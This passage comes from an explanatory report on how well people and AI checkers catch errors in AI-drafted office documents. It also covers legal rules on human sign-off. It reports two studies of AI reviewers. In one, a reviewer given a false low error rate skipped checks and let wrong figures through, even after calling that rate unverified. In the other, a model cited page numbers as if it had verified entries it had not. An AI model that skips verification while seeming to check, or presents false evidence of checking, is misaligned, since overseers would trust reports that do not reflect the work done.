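Real notes were harder to judge than the constructed ones. Among notes from commercial tools in which the census had found no error, the version with separate steps flagged 22% and the one-request version flagged 44%. Some of these notes may have had omissions that the census missed. After Fox and colleagues reset the one-request version's cut-off, it caught 32% of the notes with confirmed omissions and flagged 5% of the others. An office would similarly need a set of its own checked documents to find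 a suitable cut-off.

Both versions nearly always missed an omission when the note still mentioned the fact somewhere else. The version with separate steps caught none of 57 such omissions, and the one-request version caught four. The version with separate steps was also poor at finding false statements, so an office would have to run an ordinary checker alongside it.

The method can only find facts that are in the source. It could compare a position description with the manager's answers, for example, but it couldn't find a duty that the manager forgot to mention.

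### Combining several checkers

Litvak gave the ten psychology papers with planted errors to general language models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors for about 30 cents a paper. The weakest, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven they missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that a paper's authors had reported all their measures.

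Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems. But even different systems tend to miss the same errors. If their misses had been unrelated, the 11 systems in Litvak's results would almost certainly have found all 100 errors.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which could take up much of a reviewer's time. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments while finding its 71 errors, or about 51 per paper. Some of the other comments may describe real faults in the original papers, but a person has to read them to check. At two minutes per comment, reading GPT-5.5's comments would take about 100 minutes per paper. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments in total, and reading them all at the same rate would take about 12 hours per paper, though many presumably repeat each other.

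Clear instructions help, at least with weaker models. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in computer science papers and had two open-weight models review the papers. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked only for a review, and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's numbers and claims. The instruction takes almost no time to add, but even with it the models missed more than three quarters of the errors.

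These detection rates would probably be lower in ordinary work. *Beyond Imitation* reports that real mistakes were harder to detect than planted ones for every AI review system tested.

### Checking references and numbers

Invented references caused several of the public failures, and language models may not find them reliably. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a test in which 13 models with online search judged 50 valid and 50 invalid references. Their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The best model caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the valid ones, so a person would have had to look up 94 of the 100.

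An AI checker can also give false evidence that it checked the facts. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put errors into a table of facts taken from published sources. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed swapped rows and columns, and cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries. A reviewer who saw those page numbers could reasonably assume that the model had found each entry there.

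Ordinary software is better suited to arithmetic. *PaperAnchor* describes a tool that recomputes the numbers in a research paper each time an AI agent edits it. In a test with up to six planted errors per paper, agents without the tool left about three, while automatic recomputation left none. Refusing an edit without recomputing the numbers helped little, leaving 2.7 errors per paper. All the writers were AI agents, but the same kind of check could show a federal classifier that the points in a position description don't match the grade.

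A checker can also show an office which errors its staff tend to let through. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes one that examined 1,570 drafted replies to patients. It found 0.27 errors per draft in those staff used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so staff seem to have avoided many of the worst drafts. Failures to direct a patient to more urgent care were slightly more common in the drafts staff used, but they used only 132, so the difference of 1.1 percentage points amounts to one or two drafts.

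### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

Lijo tested whether an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, would check short financial briefs drafted by another model. Each brief covered three companies, and the reviewer could look up one line of their accounts at a time. In its instructions, each look-up counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A complete check took nine look-ups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error (27 / 600 minutes).

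In one part of the experiment, Lijo put a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. When told the true rate, the reviewer looked something up in all 40 drafts and let no wrong figures through. When told that only 3% of drafts had errors, it checked nothing in 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the values in its instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

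The reviewer's decision was reasonable given what it had been told. At an error rate of 3%, skipping the check would lose 18 minutes on average, while a complete check would take 27 minutes. The reviewer also corrected every wrong figure exposed by the lines it looked up.

Warning the model to treat the 3% figure as unverified made little difference, and 17.5% of briefs still went out with an error. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. An office that uses an AI reviewer should therefore give it a measured error rate or require a complete check regardless of the rate.

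In a separate arm, Lijo planted no errors and the drafting model made none. The reviewer, told nothing about the drafter's record, checked every line of all 20 drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting and review took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet 5.5 write the briefs without review, and cost 2.2 times as much, with no errors in either set. Lijo's audits of 140 clean briefs were enough to justify dropping the review for briefs with these stakes.

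The experiment tested AI reviewers, not people. A person told the same false rate might check anyway out of habit or professional duty, or might check even less because the work is tedious.

### Links from the draft to its source

One obvious way to help human reviewers is to show them the passage behind each statement so that they don't have to search the whole document. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge AI answers about three articles on endangered animals. 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an AI explanation of why the answer was right.

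People worked faster with either the paragraphs or the explanations than with the full article. Those with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full article, but those with the explanations missed more errors. Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each answer, so the result for explanations may not apply to an AI that looks for faults. Their results also suggest that the full source may still be better for complex answers.

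The paragraphs may also not help reviewers notice omissions, because the software chose them by searching for words in the AI's answer and could miss a fact that the answer left out. To help with omissions, a tool would also have to start from the source and show which facts are missing from the draft, much as Fox and colleagues' checker does.

Highlighting can make people faster without making them more careful. *HoT* (2025) describes a test with 63 people in which colours linked facts in a question to the AI's answer. People spent about 47 seconds on each highlighted answer, roughly 15 seconds less than without highlights. But they recognised wrong highlighted answers only 54.8% of the time, little better than chance.

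A tool that both marks suspected errors and shows the evidence produced the clearest improvement. In *GenAudit* (2024), people with the tool found 79.4% of the errors planted in short summaries, compared with 62.2% without it. Both groups worked under a time limit, so the tool improved detection without extra reading time. However, the errors came from GPT-3.5, and mistakes by current models may be harder for both people and software to notice.

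Reviewers may also expect these aids to save more time than they do. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians answered questions about patients with and without AI summaries of the records. The summaries did not save a statistically significant amount of time, yet 87.5% of the physicians said the summaries would make the work faster. Some had ignored the summaries entirely after noticing what they thought were small inaccuracies.

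A link helps only if the reviewer opens it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people often ignored links to outside sources, and another study in which people engaged more with evidence displayed within the page. An office tool could therefore show the relevant sentence from the manager's notes beside each duty.

### Marking uncertain passages

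Experiments have found little benefit from marking the passages that the AI is least sure about, which is meant to direct a reviewer's attention to the most likely errors. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered difficult medical questions with an AI's help. Those who saw no marking were right 65.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% when uncertain words were marked, 64.6% when uncertain relationships between facts were marked, and 61.7% when the whole answer had a single uncertainty rating. None of the differences in accuracy or completion time was statistically significant.

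One possible reason is that models are often confident when they are wrong. But better marks may not help much either. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied 42 professional translators correcting machine translations, a task fairly close to editing an official draft. How much the marks helped depended on the subject, the language and the translator's speed. The effects of marks made by people differed only modestly from those of automatic marks.

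Reviewers can also misunderstand a confidence rating. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that confidence ratings and source labels had small effects on how accurate people thought an answer was. The effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The researchers measured opinions of the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether such ratings and labels help people find errors in a document. They also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones.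 In an office, rejecting correct text would add to the time spent on repairs.

A tool could instead mark any information the user didn't supply. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes InkSync, which highlights text that seems to contain new information and asks the user to verify it. In a position description, this could point the manager to duties that the AI had taken from other posts, even if its confidence in them was high.

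### Requiring a reason before approval

The best evidence for a forced check comes from a randomised experiment with 129 university students. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had GPT-4.1 suggest eight changes to each student's research proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that recommended a theory supported by made-up references. Half the students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the others also had to write a short reason.

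Requiring students to give reasons made them more selective. They accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group, and 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%. The difference for sound suggestions could be due to chance.

It also took longer. Among students who didn't just accept all eight suggestions, the median time was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 without. The difference is about 22 seconds per suggestion, or roughly three minutes for each flawed suggestion kept out.

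The requirement would be less efficient in most offices, because half the students' suggestions were flawed and most offices would see a smaller share. If only one passage in 20 had a flaw and the requirement still stopped an extra 24% of the flaws, staff would spend about half an hour writing reasons for every extra flaw stopped. An office could reduce that time by asking for reasons only where errors do the most harm, such as the knowledge level in a position description.

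Many of the written reasons were superficial. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some gave the same reason for rejecting several suggestions. An official who has to explain every approval could easily do the same. The experiment covered only one class activity.

The kind of question reviewers are asked also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review AI plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Reviewers made the best judgements when asked what the plan assumed, though not statistically significantly better than when asked nothing. They made the worst judgements when asked what would happen if a step changed, yet they rated these "what if" questions as more helpful, so an office shouldn't choose a procedure just because staff like it.

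Checking earlier can save time when a mistake would affect later steps. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compares confirming an AI agent's work along the way with confirming it only at the end. Intermediate checks cut total task time by 13.5% on average. They cut it by about 29% when the error came early, but added 4.5% when it came late. In USA Class, the classifier's approval of the duties is already such a check.

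### Second readers and random audits

No experiment seems to have measured how much a second human reader adds to the review of AI drafts. If two people each caught a third of the errors, and one's misses were unrelated to the other's, together they would catch 56%. The true figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. The second reading would also roughly double the checking time.

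In Lijo's formula, two people who each read for ten minutes catch no more errors than one person who reads for twenty. A second reader is therefore most useful when they know something the first doesn't, as with a manager and a classifier.

An AI can sometimes be that second reader. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes a case in which two researchers missed a relevant study that two language models found. One case doesn't show how often this happens or how long people spend dismissing the models' mistaken suggestions.

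Random audits are also untested as a way to make people review more carefully. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes using them to check whether researchers understand AI-produced work, and calculates how many are needed. If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and an office would need 90 to reach 99%.

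Seventeen audits at 30 minutes each would take eight and a half hours. They could reveal a serious problem, but would give only a rough error rate. If four of the 17 documents failed, the true rate could be from about 7% to 50%. If staff had believed that 3% of documents had errors, even a rate of 7% would mean they should be checking more carefully.

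## The argument over relying on human sign-off

Most offices use a simpler safeguard than any of these. A named person signs off the document, which means formally approving it and taking responsibility for it. Laws and official guidance also rely on that person, but they don't specify how many errors the person should be able to catch.

### What the rules require

The best-known rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to ignore or override the output, and the supplier must help them "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority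 and support. "Support" could include time to check, but the Act sets no minimum time.

These duties don't yet apply to employment tools. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, reported in National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. By October 2026 only one had come out, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

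Even then, a drafting tool might not count as high-risk. The employment category covers recruitment, selection and decisions about the terms of people's work. The European Commission's *Employment* lists software that targets job advertisements at particular people among its examples, but excludes software that only flags discriminatory wording in advertisements. None of its examples is a tool that writes job descriptions.

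The European Commission's *Article 6* also exempts some tools that pose no significant risk, such as those that improve work a person has already finished. Polishing a manager's own list of duties would fit that exemption, but writing the duties from a two-sentence request would not. An EU government would find the exemption harder to claim for a tool like USA Class because the text supports a pay grade. Adding a reviewer wouldn't be enough, since human involvement alone doesn't change a tool's classification under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

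Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required organisations to label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that they can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission's guidelines (July 2026) require someone who knows the subject to examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting the grammar or approving the text after a glance is not enough. If an AI system makes a substantive change after sign-off, the exception to the labelling requirement no longer applies, so the office must review the text again or label it.

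This is the closest the Act comes to defining a proper check, but it doesn't apply to most office documents. The guidelines exclude professional correspondence and internal texts, so a letter to an applicant or a position description on a staff network needs no label. The definition also covers only what reviewers do, so a reviewer could examine a text in good faith, miss two thirds of the errors, as the physicians did, and still meet it.

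Guidance in other countries is more general. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to provide human oversight and train the staff involved when AI output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. An AI-drafted position description might meet that test, because the grade determines pay, unless the classifier's own judgement counts as the main basis. The UK government's *AI Playbook*, also from 2025, asks departments for "meaningful human control at the right stages". Australia's Digital Transformation Agency says public servants who use generative AI should be able to explain, justify and take ownership of their advice and decisions.

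### Whether people can do what the rules ask

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made with no human involvement, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green's argument against them has four steps:

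1. Human oversight protects the public only if people can recognise bad output and correct it.
2. Most research finds that people can't do this reliably. They defer to automated advice, and when they do override it, they often make the result worse.
3. The rules therefore don't provide the protection they promise.
4. They still reassure politicians and the public, so agencies adopt tools that they should have improved or rejected.

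Most of the evidence for the second step concerns predictions and identifications. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the US have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. None of this research tested people checking a draft written by a language model, so each premise needs to be examined separately.

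| Green's premise | Algorithmic decisions | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| People defer to automated output | Supported by many studies | Probably carries over, though the size of the effect is unclear |
| The overseer is worse at the task than the tool | Often the reason for adopting the tool | Often false, since a manager may know the post better than the model does |
| Overrides tend to make results worse | Supported for risk scores | Doesn't carry over to facts the reviewer can look up |
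| Some tools are unjust even when accurate | Facial recognition, in Green's view | Seldom relevant to a letter or job description |
| Oversight makes weak tools seem safe | Supported by examples | Could carry over |

The difference is clearest in the premise about overrides. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, but a manager can find out whether a post involves supervising anyone. Correcting an error about that can only improve the document. Edits to a grading statement are closer to Green's cases, because two qualified classifiers could reasonably disagree about them.

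Even for algorithmic decisions, some evidence supports human oversight. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's wrong scores, and acknowledges that better procedures could improve oversight. But Green doubts that training would solve the problem, because earlier research found that it reduces automation bias without eliminating it. If so, a supplier could meet Article 14's requirement to keep overseers aware of automation bias without making them much better at catching errors.

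The claim about false reassurance doesn't depend on what the tool produces. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but answered criticism by calling it a "second opinion" that staff had to review. OPM's director similarly called USA Class's output "ready to use", while the tool's terms make users responsible for validating what it writes. These examples show that officials can present a tool as both reliable and in need of review, but not that an agency would have tested the tool more thoroughly without a reviewer to rely on.

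### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish made a related argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, despite having had little control over the failure, and that this protects the system and the organisations behind it. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

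Green describes a more recent case from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies that sold the technology more responsible.

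The premise about control only partly fits drafting. A pilot in an emergency has minutes or seconds to act and can't put the aircraft aside, whereas a reviewer can look up a fact, delete a paragraph or write the document by hand. But the reviewer may have no say in which model the office buys, whether the draft links to its sources, or how many documents are due that day. If that workload leaves four minutes to read a document, the reviewer has little real control over it, despite being free to change every word.

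The public failures described earlier give mixed support to the premise about blame. South Africa suspended two officials over its draft AI policy, but the West Midlands force lost its chief constable, and Deloitte repaid part of its fee. These were public scandals, which put pressure on leaders. But if a job description has the wrong grade, the classifier who approved it may be the only person anyone questions.

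### What supporters of sign-off can reply

One reply is that a person who has to answer for a document has a reason to check it. The experiment with managers partly supports this, because those who thought an "AI employee" had written the draft felt less accountable and found fewer errors. But signing may give people only a weak incentive to check if they seldom face consequences for errors.

Lijo's threshold, the draft error rate below which checking isn't worth the time, shows how weak that incentive can be. In the earlier invented example, finding an error takes 10 minutes on average and repairing it takes 15. If only one missed error in 20 is traced to the signatory, who then loses ten hours dealing with it, the expected loss per missed error is 30 minutes. The threshold is then 10 / (30 − 15), or 67%. With errors in 30% of drafts, a signatory who considered only the personal consequences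 would approve every draft unread.

If audits traced half of the missed errors back to the signatory, the expected loss would rise to 300 minutes and the threshold would fall to about 3.5%. The same signatory would have good reason to check. Many people check carefully out of professional duty alone, but an office that relies on accountability should tell signatories about the errors they miss. Accountability also can't help a signatory find an error that the available documents don't reveal.

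Supporters can also point out that many drafts carry low stakes. If 30% of drafts contain errors and the search and repair times stay the same, looking for errors is worthwhile only if a missed one wastes more than about 48 minutes. An error in a meeting reminder might waste less. This doesn't contradict Green, whose proposals cover only uses above some threshold of risk. But one document can contain both trivial and serious errors. In a job description, a clumsy sentence wastes little time, while a wrong statement about the required knowledge can change the pay grade.

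Another reply is that documents people write without AI contain errors too, as the audit of clinicians' notes showed. This is a good answer to calls to ban AI drafts for being imperfect, but a poor defence of sign-off. If reviewers miss many errors in human writing, there is reason to doubt their signatures on those documents as well. Green asks for a more useful comparison, with evidence that people make better decisions with the algorithm than without it.

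Finally, an office can fit the review to the risk, as Article 14 already requires for high-risk systems. Green also varies the human role, based on how much judgement a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, Green would let the algorithm do most of the work. Green warns that too much human involvement in these cases could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm isn't trustworthy, Green would have people decide alone.

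Grading a federal job needs judgement, and OPM has published no error rate for USA Class. A strict reading of Green's scheme would therefore leave the work to people until there is such evidence. That seems too strict for a tool that only drafts text, because a human classifier can check the text against the manager's answers and still set the grade. But the scheme does show a gap in the reply about risk, since an office can't fit its review to a risk it hasn't measured.

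### Evidence before adoption

Green would require an agency to show, before adopting a tool for high-stakes decisions, that people can oversee it and that it improves the results. Developers would run experiments first with ordinary people and then with the staff who would use the tool, and the agency would keep monitoring it after adoption. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which the city council decides whether departments may use a surveillance technology.

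A public vote would be excessive for a tool that drafts job descriptions, but the office could test its reviewers. For example, ten managers could each review eight drafts, four of which contain one planted error each. At 20 minutes per draft, the reviews would take about 27 hours in total and give the managers 40 chances to catch an error. If they caught half, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Even with an estimate this imprecise, the office could learn whether its reviewers catch nearly everything or miss a large share.

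The drafts would have to describe posts that each manager knows, because otherwise nobody could notice a missing duty. Someone would have to prepare them separately for each manager and keep the planted errors out of real files. An office that writes 40 descriptions a year and saves an hour on each would spend about two thirds of the time saved in the first year on the reviews alone. It would make more sense for a central body such as OPM to run the test for many agencies, although Green notes that how staff respond to a tool depends on local details.

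### Checks matched to the cost of an error

To vary the depth of review, an office would first have to list the errors that matter in a job description and estimate how serious the later consequences of each would be. It could then require a classification specialist to check the knowledge level and main duties in every draft against the manager's notes and the grading standard, and ask for only a quick read of the general introduction. The manager would have to confirm that each listed duty is accurate and that no important duty is missing.

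The office would also have to audit some drafts to find out how often they are wrong, and count the harm to other people, such as an employee whose grade is too low.

### Time to check

An office could also allow for checking when it sets workloads. In the invented example with errors in 30% of drafts, the best check takes about 29 minutes and each description takes 43 minutes in all, so one person could finish about ten in a 7.5-hour day. If the office expected 20, each would get 22.5 minutes, leaving slightly under ten minutes for checking after instructions, waiting and repairs. About 11% of the descriptions would then go out with an error, instead of 1.7%. The person signing them would be responsible for errors that the quota had made likely, which is close to the situation Elish describes.

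Allowing the full 43 minutes would still save 77 minutes compared with writing by hand. The office would have to time some careful reviews and base its targets on them. Hiring managers seldom have a daily quota for job descriptions, but they do have a post to fill, so the office would have to set them a deadline that leaves time to compare the draft with the actual job before the vacancy opens.
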